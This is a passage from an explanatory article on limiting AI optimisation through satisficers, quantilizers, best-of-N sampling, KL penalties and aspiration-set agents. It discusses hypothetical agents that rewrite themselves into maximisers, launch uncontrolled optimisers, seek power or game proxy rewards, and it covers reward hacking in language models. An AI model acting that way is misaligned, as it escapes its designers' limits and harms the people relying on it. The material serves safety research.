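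The rule also doesn't settle what is fair. A responder who insists on $8 could use the same formula to punish every lower offer, and participants in *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum* disagree about whether such a refusal is a threat. If the responder accepts nothing less than $8, the proposer can likewise offer it only 62% of the time, so that she averages $4.96 and would have done better to ask for $5. But two stubborn agents with different ideas of fairness will still lose many deals. *Ultimatum Game* also acknowledges that nobody had derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice.

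### What tolerance makes possible

Tolerance can also let two agents cooperate where strict optimisers would fail to. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the two players know they will play exactly 40 rounds. A strict optimiser defects in the last round because its choice can't affect any later round. Both players can foresee this, so they know that cooperating in round 39 won't lead the other to cooperate in round 40, and they defect in round 39 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If each knows that the other is a strict optimiser, and knows that the other knows it, and so on, they defect throughout and finish with 40 points each.

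Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for good. Against such a player, the best possible deviation is to defect in the last round only, which brings 5 instead of 3. Defecting one round earlier gains 2 at once but loses 2 in the final round, and defecting before that is worse still. The most anyone can gain by deviating is therefore 2 points in the whole game. Over T rounds that is an average of 2/T, so players who ignore average gains of up to 0.05 can keep cooperating if

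2/T ≤ 0.05, or T ≥ 40

With 40 rounds they finish with 120 points each, three times what the strict optimisers get.

Game theorists call this an ε-equilibrium, a set of plans from which no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own plan. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), the economist Roy Radner applied the idea to firms that decide how much to produce in an industry with a long but limited life. He found that firms can collude if they are satisfied with getting close to their best responses. The firms gain by restricting output at the expense of their customers, who pay higher prices.

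The result depends on which rounds the players average over. In the last round alone, defecting gains 2, which is forty times the tolerance. Players who averaged only over the remaining rounds would defect for the last 39. They would therefore cooperate for one round of a 40-round game and for 961 rounds of a 1,000-round game.

A tolerant player can also do well against a strict optimiser who knows how she plays. He cooperates for 39 rounds and defects in the last, so he scores 122 points and she scores 117. He has exploited her, but she still has nearly three times the 40 points she would get if both were strict optimisers. If he defects from the start, she loses the first round, defects from then on and finishes with 39, only one point fewer than if she had never tried to cooperate.

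## Does a "good enough" threshold make an AI agent stop?

A threshold removes an agent's reason to do more than enough, but it doesn't prevent the agent from doing more. An agent that accepts any plan above its threshold may choose an extreme one, and sometimes it can reach the threshold only by acting like a strict optimiser.

### Why a satisficer might rewrite itself

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips it makes, and it accepts any plan with an expected utility of at least 9. Once it is 90% sure that it has made ten paperclips, it can stop, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't need to make more or keep recounting. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, who calls strict optimisers "maximisers", argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this restraint may not last if the agent can change its own program.

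His argument relies on an inequality. If U is the agent's utility and E its expected value, then

E[U, if an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U, if an otherwise identical agent satisfices U]

A strict optimiser will on average do at least as well as a satisficer by the satisficer's own measure, because the satisficer sometimes makes a decision with a lower expected utility. Armstrong allowed for an exception where others penalise an agent for being an optimiser.

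A satisficer with a plan for reaching its target could therefore turn itself into a strict optimiser and let that carry out the plan. This is easier if the plan is complicated and rewriting itself is simple. Armstrong concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous, unless programmers manage to ban every variant of this self-modification.

The inequality only shows that becoming an optimiser is acceptable to the satisficer. If the agent already expects to reach its target, remaining a satisficer is acceptable too. But a reader posting as BruceyB described a game show in which remaining a satisficer isn't good enough.

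Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips. The host tosses a coin. If Sally loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, which she can turn down to get 10 instead. As a satisficer she would take the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, her prospects are:

Stay a satisficer: ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

Become a strict optimiser: ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Only the second meets her target, so she rewrites herself before the coin lands. Her target is an average of 9, so she needs the 10 if she wins to make up for the 8 she gets if she loses. Once she has won the toss, she no longer counts the 8, and 9 seems enough. Choosing between the two prizes at random wouldn't help. If she refuses the 9 with probability p, she averages 8.5 + 0.5p, which reaches 9 only when p is 1.

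Sally could decide beforehand to refuse the 9 and keep to that decision, without becoming an optimiser in everything she does. An agent that always chose a whole strategy at the start would do this without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent would behave like a strict optimiser in many situations. If it couldn't work out every strategy in advance, it might turn itself into a strict optimiser as a precaution. Another reader pointed out that a satisficer and an optimiser would still differ when several strategies met the threshold, because the satisficer would not have to take the best.

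### Capping the average or the outcome

Sally's decision depends on where her limit applies. One kind of satisficer caps the expected number of paperclips at 9, so it values a plan at min(E[U], 9). Another caps the number at 9 in each possible outcome and then takes the average, so it values a plan at E[min(U, 9)].

| Plan | Expected paperclips | Capped average, min(E[U], 9) | Capped outcome, E[min(U, 9)] |
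|---|---|---|---|
| 9 for certain | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 99% chance of 20, otherwise none | 19.8 | 9 | 8.91 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹, otherwise none | 10 | 9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The last gamble, from the discussion of Armstrong's post, will almost certainly produce nothing, but its possible prize is so large that the average is 10 paperclips. An agent with a capped average is indifferent between this gamble and nine certain paperclips, while a strict optimiser prefers the gamble. An agent with a capped outcome takes the certain nine, because a vast number of paperclips is worth no more to it than nine.

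Capping the outcome also removes Sally's reason to rewrite herself. Nine and ten paperclips now count the same, so she averages 8.5 whichever prize she takes. Handing control to an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible could leave her worse off, because it might gamble away a guaranteed nine.

But an agent with a capped outcome is still a strict optimiser, so, like the broom with the cauldron, it has an incentive to keep making sure it has reached the cap. In *Anti-Pascaline satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) suggested treating the small remaining chance of failure as zero.

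Suppose the agent's utility is capped at ten paperclips and there is a probability ε that it has made none. Its expected utility is 10(1 − ε), which it would treat as 10 whenever ε is small enough. With a cut-off of 0.001, an agent that is 99.9% sure it has made ten gains nothing by checking again. Armstrong acknowledged that it might still check, because this rounding removes the incentive to check but doesn't prevent it.

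### Which acceptable plan?

In 2015 Armstrong came to think that the main trouble with satisficers was that a threshold determines which plans are acceptable but not which of them the agent will choose. He considered this a bigger problem than the risk that satisficers would turn into optimisers. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. Pressing the button and stopping would meet the threshold, but so would turning itself into a strict optimiser and then pressing the button, or sending out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese before pressing it.

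A satisficer treats every plan above its threshold as equally acceptable, so ties are normal and it needs a way to break them. A strict optimiser needs one too, but exact ties for first place are rare. A designer who wants the satisficer to choose the least disruptive plan has to add that preference separately.

An agent forbidden to rewrite itself could still build a separate optimiser. If it wants nine paperclips, it might launch a program that gathers resources and makes as many as it can, and that program would keep going after the agent has its nine. Even a program that isn't an optimiser could be dangerous, since a paperclip machine that copied itself could also get out of control. In the 2011 discussion, Armstrong agreed that a rule against releasing "a maximiser or something similar" would be very tricky to write.

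He had also tried to design an agent that would keep its expected utility above the threshold permanently. Such an agent could reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off, since no new information could then lower its estimate.

One reader was more hopeful and thought a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might end in defeat. But this risk would restrain an agent only if its chance of winning were low enough to put the plan below its threshold.

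### Do satisficers seek power?

An agent that chooses at random among acceptable plans may still favour plans that keep it running. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a result about this and illustrate it with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player avoids ghosts in a maze. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, but if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple.

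Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible utility functions. The satisficer has a threshold of 3 and chooses at random among the outcomes that meet it.

| Utility of dying | Number of utility functions | Strict optimiser survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | never | half the time |
| 5 | 2 | always | half the time |
| 0 | 2 | always | always |

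Averaged over all six, each agent survives two thirds of the time, and changing the threshold would not alter that average. The agents respond only to how much an outcome is worth, so across the six they choose each of the three outcomes equally often, and two of those outcomes require Pac-Man to stay alive.

Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this result retargetability. A way of choosing is retargetable from dying to surviving if changing the agent's goals can switch its choice from death to survival. If a utility function makes the strict optimiser choose death, swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping the values of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each goal that favours dying therefore has two counterparts that favour surviving. An agent that went left whatever its goals were would not be retargetable, so the theorem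 wouldn't apply to it.

More generally, let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger set that contains n copies of A. Take any utility function and rearrange its values among the outcomes in every possible way. If the choice is retargetable in n distinct ways, then

(number of arrangements that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

An arrangement favours B if it makes the agent more likely to choose from B than from A. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2. For the optimiser, four arrangements favour survival and two favour death, so the formula gives 4 ≥ 2 × 2. For the satisficer, two favour survival, four are ties and none favours death, so it gives 2 ≥ 2 × 0.

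The theorem covers every decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utility, including always choosing the worst option, provided the swaps leave the full list of options unchanged. "Power" means the ability to reach many different outcomes. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with fewer outcomes to choose from, so most arrangements of its goals favour staying on, whether it optimises or satisfices.

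An agent also has to be capable of reaching those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game that is hard for AI agents because rewards are rare. The learning method DQN explores too little to leave the first room, so changing the rewards can't get it to a different room. They expect better methods to be easier to redirect by changing the rewards, and they speculate that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

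The agent must also be choosing among final outcomes, not just single moves. Driving to a random destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random, because a satisficer that picks a random acceptable destination still has to stay on the road long enough to get there.

### Counting goals

The theorem counts possible goals, but it doesn't show how likely an agent is to have any of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of reassigning his values among these options would favour a crime, but that wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. His upbringing and moral sense make some assignments far more likely than others, and training may do the same for an AI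 agent.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if being switched off led to "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent could never leave. With enough of these states, the same theorem would imply that most goals favour entering Dreamland, so designers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland to the agent's options. If that seems too easy because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour in the first place.

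Alexander Turner himself has become sceptical of such arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) rejected the claim that training will probably produce deceptive AI systems because more of the possible goals would lead to deception. By the same reasoning, neural networks should almost never work on new data, because far more of the functions that fit their training data would fail on new data than succeed, but trained networks often do work. He described his own two papers on power-seeking as "irrelevant counting arguments".

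Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent with randomly chosen goals and finds some truth in the original claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for those with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so his results don't directly apply to satisficers.

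Turner and Tadepalli's theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a threshold to prevent power-seeking, but it is much weaker evidence that a particular satisficer, trained in a particular way, will seek power.

### Is the conclusion built into the definition?

One critic in the 2011 discussion called Armstrong's argument tautological, because a utility function is supposed to cover everything an agent cares about, including being satisfied. Armstrong had given his satisficer the utility function of an agent that always wants more paperclips, then added a threshold from outside. The critic thought it unsurprising that the agent would drop the threshold once it could. An agent whose utility function rose to 9 and then stayed level would have no reason to become a paperclip optimiser, and one whose utility fell to zero at 11 paperclips would have a reason not to.

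Armstrong replied that both these agents are already strict optimisers, because each maximises a utility function with a limit. Satisficers tend to become optimisers under his definition, but are optimisers from the start under the critic's. The two agreed that they now differed only over wording.

The definition matters in practice, though, because an agent may override a threshold that is separate from its goals, as Sally did, but has no reason to remove a ceiling in its utility function.

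### Adding an upper limit

A satisficer can always become an optimiser because, if one plan is good enough, any plan with a higher expected utility is good enough too. *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) avoids this argument in another way, by considering an agent that wants its expected utility to lie between two bounds. If that agent turned itself into a strict optimiser, it might overshoot the upper bound.

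Suppose the agent receives two random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeps one as its utility. Always keeping the larger gives an average of 2/3, and choosing at random gives 1/2. The agent can't always keep the larger number if its target is an average very close to 1/2, but it has to behave almost exactly like an optimiser if the target is very close to 2/3. The upper limit restrains the agent only if that limit is below the best result the agent could achieve.

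Such an agent can behave strangely. In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, also from 2017, Armstrong gives it three options worth 0, 5 and 10, and it wants an expected utility between 4 and 6. Chance will remove one option, and the agent must choose between the other two. It can meet its target by planning to take 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, which gives

(0 + 5 + 10) / 3 = 5

These choices are circular, like the preferences that money pumps exploit. But no strict ranking of the options from best to worst would meet the target. An agent with such a ranking would get its favourite in two of the three cases and its second choice in the other. Depending on the ranking, it would average 1.67, 3.33, 6.67 or 8.33, all outside the range. The agent can avoid circular choices, however, by waiting to see which option disappears, taking 5 if it is available, and otherwise tossing a coin between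 0 and 10.

When there is no uncertainty, the agent can also turn itself into a strict optimiser of a different utility function, which is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it. If its goal is to keep its estimate in the range, it may avoid learning the truth. Armstrong gives the example of an agent whose goal is to believe something with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If a video would settle the question, the agent is better off not watching it. He called the design highly unstable and thought such an agent would usually rewrite itself into something else.

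An upper limit on the average doesn't rule out extreme plans either. The agent could take a gamble with a 50% chance of carrying out an extreme plan worth 10 and a 50% chance of getting nothing, which averages 5. One reader suggested also limiting the variance, which would exclude this gamble. But the agent could still seize a factory, make ten paperclips and throw five away to stay within both limits.

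## Can an agent choose at random among good options instead of taking the best?

An agent can draw at random from the best of a set of ordinary actions, which keeps an extreme action unlikely even if it scores highest. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this design in 2015 and named it the quantilizer. A satisficer's threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan it will choose, but a quantilizer has a definite rule:

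1. Start from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, which the designer trusts to be safe on the whole. It might contain the actions people would take, weighted by how likely they are to take them.
2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and draw one of them at random in proportion to those probabilities.

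With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the highest-scoring action on the list. For values in between, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, describes the agent as a compromise between a human and a strict optimiser. A program meant to cure cancer but scored only on cancer rates could raise its score by giving patients some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people almost never would.

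### The guarantee

Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it must multiply each one's probability by 1/q to bring the total to 1. An action on the boundary may get less, and the rest get nothing. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the estimated utility leaves out. If C is never negative, then

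E[C under Q] = Σ Q(a)·C(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·C(a) = (1/q)·E[C under D]

The expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't have to know which actions are harmful, only that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with estimated utilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 100. The action that scores 100 causes a hidden harm of 1,000, and the others cause none.

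| Agent | Average estimated utility | Expected hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 50.05 | 1 | 49.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95.05 | 10 | 85.05 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.55 | 100 | −0.45 |
| Strict optimiser | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Drawing from about the top 141 actions works best here, giving a true value of 85.9. A smaller q adds little utility because the top scores are already close together, but it quickly makes the bad action more likely.

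Skipping the top few actions as well would help in this example only because the harm happens to be at the very top. If the designer knows only the average hidden cost of the base distribution, the harm could just as well be in the 50th action, so skipping the top would lose utility without improving the guarantee. Skipping makes sense when there is a separate reason to distrust the highest scores.

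Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better trade-off under these assumptions. An agent that makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does would exceed the limit if all the hidden cost lay in that action. A quantilizer gets the most utility within the limit because it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

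### When it beats imitation and optimisation

The guarantee assumes that hidden effects are only ever bad. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what happens without that assumption. He split an action's true value into the reward the designer wrote down and a hidden part that could be positive or negative, and required only that the hidden part average at least −k among human demonstrations of the task. If no action can be more than c better than its written reward suggests, but actions can be arbitrarily worse, a quantilizer has the best worst-case result:

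average written reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

If hidden benefits have no upper limit, this guarantee disappears. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions brings a hidden benefit of a million and another a hidden loss of a million. Imitating the demonstrations breaks even on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 might keep the harmful action and drop the beneficial one, in which case it would lose 10,000 on average. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation provides any guarantee. When hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation provides the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

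Quantilizing also has to gain enough utility to justify the added risk. If the estimated utilities in the example ran only from 50 to 51, imitation would be the better choice, because drawing from the top half would raise the average utility by about 0.25 but raise the possible hidden harm from 1 to 2.

Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the agent's reward was only a proxy for good performance. In one, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring fraction of games that people had played, and they outperformed the optimisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a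 pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The programs only approximated a quantilizer, since they had to learn the base distribution from a limited number of games.

### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. A random pick is very likely to be safe, whereas someone who searches for the most extreme apple might always end up with the rotten one. However, the designer needs a trusted distribution to pick from, like the mostly sound heap, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where it would come from.

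The usual suggestion is to draw the agent's options from a model of human behaviour. A very accurate model of a person might predict a single action with near certainty, so the agent would have almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more options, but some would be mistakes by the model rather than things a person might do.

The choice of q is also risky. According to *Embedded Agency*, performance seems to improve as the designer adjusts q, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the example, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the estimated utility by 4.5 but eliminates the true value.

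The limit applies to average costs, not to each action, so it offers no protection against harm that is already too common in the base distribution. If people cause a serious accident once in 1,000 attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 could cause one every time.

Some behaviour is harmless only because it is rare. Suppose one customer in 1,000 who wants a refund writes to the company's chief executive, and this usually works. A refund agent with q = 0.01 could write to the chief executive in up to one case in ten. At that rate, a million refund requests would produce 100,000 letters instead of 1,000. The proof assumes that each action does the same harm however often agents take it, so 100 times as many letters would do 100 times the harm. If the total harm instead grew with the square of the number of letters, it would be 10,000 times as great.

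A quantilizer can also be too weak for the task. If only one ordinary attempt in a billion would succeed, the agent needs a q of about a billionth to succeed reliably, and the limit on hidden harm then allows up to a billion times as much as ordinary behaviour would cause. The agent can never choose an action that the base distribution excludes. In a blog post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey suggested that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a human is enough, provided that people convey everything important through either the stated goal or their own example. *Quantilization*, a reference page on a discussion forum, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design that engineers could build.

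A quantilizer, like a satisficer, might replace itself with a strict optimiser. MIRI argued that this is less of a danger with a quantilizer, because handing control to an optimiser is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would almost never do it, a quantilizer is unlikely to. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its own rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on power-seeking also covers quantilizers when the base distribution gives every option the same probability. The protection therefore has to come from an unequal base distribution in which power-seeking is rare.

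### Many steps in a row

The 1/q limit applies to a single draw. An agent that quantilizes separately at each of n steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as under the base distribution. Suppose a disaster requires the same one-in-ten choice six times in a row. A person whose choices follow the base distribution would cause it once in a million attempts. If that choice scores best each time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always causes the disaster.

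The risk doesn't multiply in this way if the steps are unrelated and their harms add up. Each step's expected harm is then at most ten times the base level, and so is the total. The agent could also restore the original limit by drawing one complete plan from the top tenth of plans and following it to the end. But a plan in the top tenth of what people would do over a year may not be much better than an ordinary year's work.

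Vanessa Kosoy found a way between these two in 2018, for an agent that moves among a finite number of states and knows how its actions change them. Her design limits how much time the agent spends in each state, compared with a trusted reference agent. Let Z(s) be the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, with later steps counting for less, and let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference agent. The agent chooses its behaviour to maximise

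E[R] − η · maxₛ Z(s)/Z₀(s)

where R is the reward and η is the weight on possible hidden harm. The last term is the worst case that can arise if every state has an unknown penalty and these penalties average at most 1 for the reference agent.

Suppose the reference agent spends 1% of its time in a server room. The penalty for being there could be as high as 100, since the reference agent's average penalty would then be 0.01 × 100 = 1. An agent that spent 5% of its time there would have an average penalty of 5, the ratio of 5% to 1%. The agent therefore goes there more often only if the extra reward outweighs the extra penalty.

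If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the previous one, the agent can follow this rule by looking only at its current state, though it generally has to randomise. Kosoy (2018) showed in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* that a computer can find the exact solution in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The penalty applies to individual states, so the method doesn't detect harm from a combination of steps unless the state description records those steps.

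### Keeping the best of several answers

Developers of language models use a simple method called best-of-N sampling that closely resembles quantilizing. The model writes N answers to the same question, an evaluator called a reward model gives each one a proxy score, and the program returns the highest-scoring answer.

Best-of-N can return a particular answer only if the model writes it at least once in N attempts, and the probability of that is at most N times the probability of writing it in one attempt. It therefore has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N, but its answers rank lower on average. With N = 10, its answer beats an average of 90.9% of the model's ordinary answers, by the N/(N + 1) rule for offers, while the answer from a quantilizer with q = 0.1 beats an average of 95%.

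The guarantee allows a good deal of harm when N is large. If the model writes a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 512 contains at least one about 40% of the time. If the reward model scores harmful answers highest, the program returns one whenever the batch contains one.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that as N grows, true quality changes direction at most once under best-of-N. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. In the third case they call the peak the hacking threshold. Suppose an answer's true quality equals the share of ordinary answers it outscores, except that the top 5% by score are worthless. The average quality of the answer returned is then

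N/(N + 1) × 0.95ᴺ⁺¹

| N | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

The peak is at N = 4, even though the reward model scores 95% of answers correctly. A quantilizer that drew from the top 31% would average 0.69.

Experiments with real models show the same rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generate up to 512 answers to each question in three tests: GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks). They also tried a method they call caution, which lowers the scores of unusual answers. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representations of typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so the program subtracts a penalty proportional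 to the error from the answer's score.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at the best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

In one case, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, orderly but wrong solution to a laundry problem. With the penalty, it fell to 996th place. On the two harder tests, the program did best when it returned the most typical answer without using the reward model. Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on GSM8K, so the penalty carried over to other kinds of question. But it also favours familiar formatting and could reject a good answer because it is original.

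Khalaf and colleagues studied a softer method that, like a quantilizer, doesn't always return the top answer. It draws one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 all the answers are equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. In a test where the reward model was wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached roughly 50. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian et al., 2026) also found that softening the choice reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

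Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the right λ or N requires true quality scores for a sample of answers, perhaps from a slower and better judge. In some of their other tests, the reward model's scores conflicted with true quality from the start, and the best setting was no selection at all.

### Penalising distance from the original model

A developer can also train the model to earn higher scores while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. This is common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on scores learned from people's judgements. If π₀ is the original model, π the new one and U the score, training aims to maximise

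E[U] − β · Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the original's. β sets the strength of the penalty. A quantilizer makes each answer it keeps 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its KL divergence from that distribution is log(1/q), or about 2.3 when q is 0.1.

This penalty depends on an average, unlike the quantilizer's limit, so a model can make one answer far more likely if it still gives that answer rarely. Suppose the original model would write a certain answer once in 10¹² attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at a million. A new model that writes it once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 1,000. The answer is now a billion times as likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. A quantilizer with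 the same divergence couldn't make any answer more than 2% more likely.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen whenever the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. Some new model then has an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes from errors in the score and not from true quality, the new model's answers may be no better than the original's. If errors and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

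The same contrast appears when an agent chooses at random among all options scoring above a threshold. If errors are independent and heavy-tailed, the average true value of those options returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. This also applies to a quantilizer as q shrinks. Its guarantee limits the harm for any given q but doesn't ensure that higher scores bring any benefit.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails, although one test with random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would earn an extreme score. If 1% of answers had used the best text they found, the average score would have risen by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. That gain is very small for so much divergence, so these reward models didn't have the low-divergence exploit that the theorem describes. Future reward models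 may have heavier tails, and errors in practice are probably not independent of quality. Even with heavy tails, training might not find one of the bad solutions, since the theorem proves only that they exist. A developer can rule out this failure by capping the score of each answer.

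## Can an agent aim for a range instead of a maximum?

An agent can aim for a range of results instead of a maximum. If the range is within its reach and it predicts the effects of its actions correctly, it can ensure that its results fall within the range on average. Armstrong's agent with two bounds had a goal of this kind. Dima, Fischer and colleagues worked out how such an agent can choose its actions one step at a time in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). Their work grew out of SatisfIA, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research.

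The user tells the agent which quantities to track and gives it an aspiration set, a range of acceptable expected totals for those quantities. Suppose an agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most €1 each. If o is the number of oranges, a the number of apples and c the total cost in euros, the acceptable totals are those with o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10. As with Simon's separate minimum levels, the agent doesn't need to combine the numbers into one score.

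The set applies to averages, so an agent that brought back twenty pieces half the time and none the other half would also satisfy it. The user can rule this out by making the probability of an event one of the quantities, for example by requiring at least a 95% chance of exactly ten pieces.

### Passing the target along

Suppose the agent tracks one quantity and aims for an expected total of 5. It can start with action A or action B. Depending on what it does afterwards, A can lead to any expected total from 0 to 4, and B to any from 3 to 10.

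The crudest way for an agent to average 5 is to toss a coin at the start and then do everything it can to reach either 10 or 0. SatisfIA illustrates the danger with an agent that must return the world's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. The agent could choose at random, with suitable probabilities, between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

Instead, Dima and colleagues have the agent give each action a target that the action can reach. It can take B and carry the target of 5 forward. It can also take A one time in three, aiming for 4, and take B otherwise, aiming for 5.5:

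1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 5.5 = 5

More generally, if A aims for a and B aims for some b above 5, the agent takes A with probability (b − 5)/(b − a). With A aiming for 4 and B for 10, it could take A five times in six, but it would have to go to extremes whenever it took B. A wider aspiration set gives the agent more choice. If any expected total from 4 to 6 is acceptable, it can take A every time and aim for 4.

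After acting, the agent observes its new situation and adjusts its target. Suppose B is equally likely to lead to a poor situation, where the agent can still reach totals of 1 to 8, or a good one, where it can reach 5 to 12. The target of 5 was two sevenths of the way from 3 to 10, so the agent now aims two sevenths of the way up the new range. Its new target is 3 in the poor situation and 7 in the good one, which still averages 5. The agent repeats these two adjustments until the task ends.

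The rule keeps the average result within the target range, but not every individual result. In one of SatisfIA's examples, an agent wants one apple and can buy one or none on each of two days. The basic algorithm decides by coin toss each day, so the agent ends up with one apple only half the time, although it could have guaranteed this by buying on only one of the days.

The agent needs a few complete plans whose expected results surround the target. Two plans are enough for one quantity, three for two, and d + 1 for d. For one quantity, the two plans are those with the highest and lowest expected totals, so the agent has to work out how to maximise the quantity even though it isn't trying to maximise it.

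Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals always land in the aspiration set if the set is within reach and three further conditions hold:

- The agent's model gives the right probabilities.
- The world has a finite number of situations.
- The agent never returns to an earlier situation. Counting the time as part of the situation ensures this.

Outside a simulation, the hardest condition to meet is an accurate model.

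Preparation time for a task grows in proportion to the number of combinations of situation, action and next situation. After that, the time per step grows with the number of actions but not with the number of situations. In a world with 20 situations and three actions in each, the agent has 60 pairs of situation and action to consider, whereas an agent that ranked complete plans would have about 3.5 billion plans to consider. Extra quantities add a polynomial amount of work per step. Dima and colleagues couldn't prove how long it takes to find the d + 1 plans, but their simulations suggest that the number of attempts grows in proportion to d.

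### Using the remaining freedom

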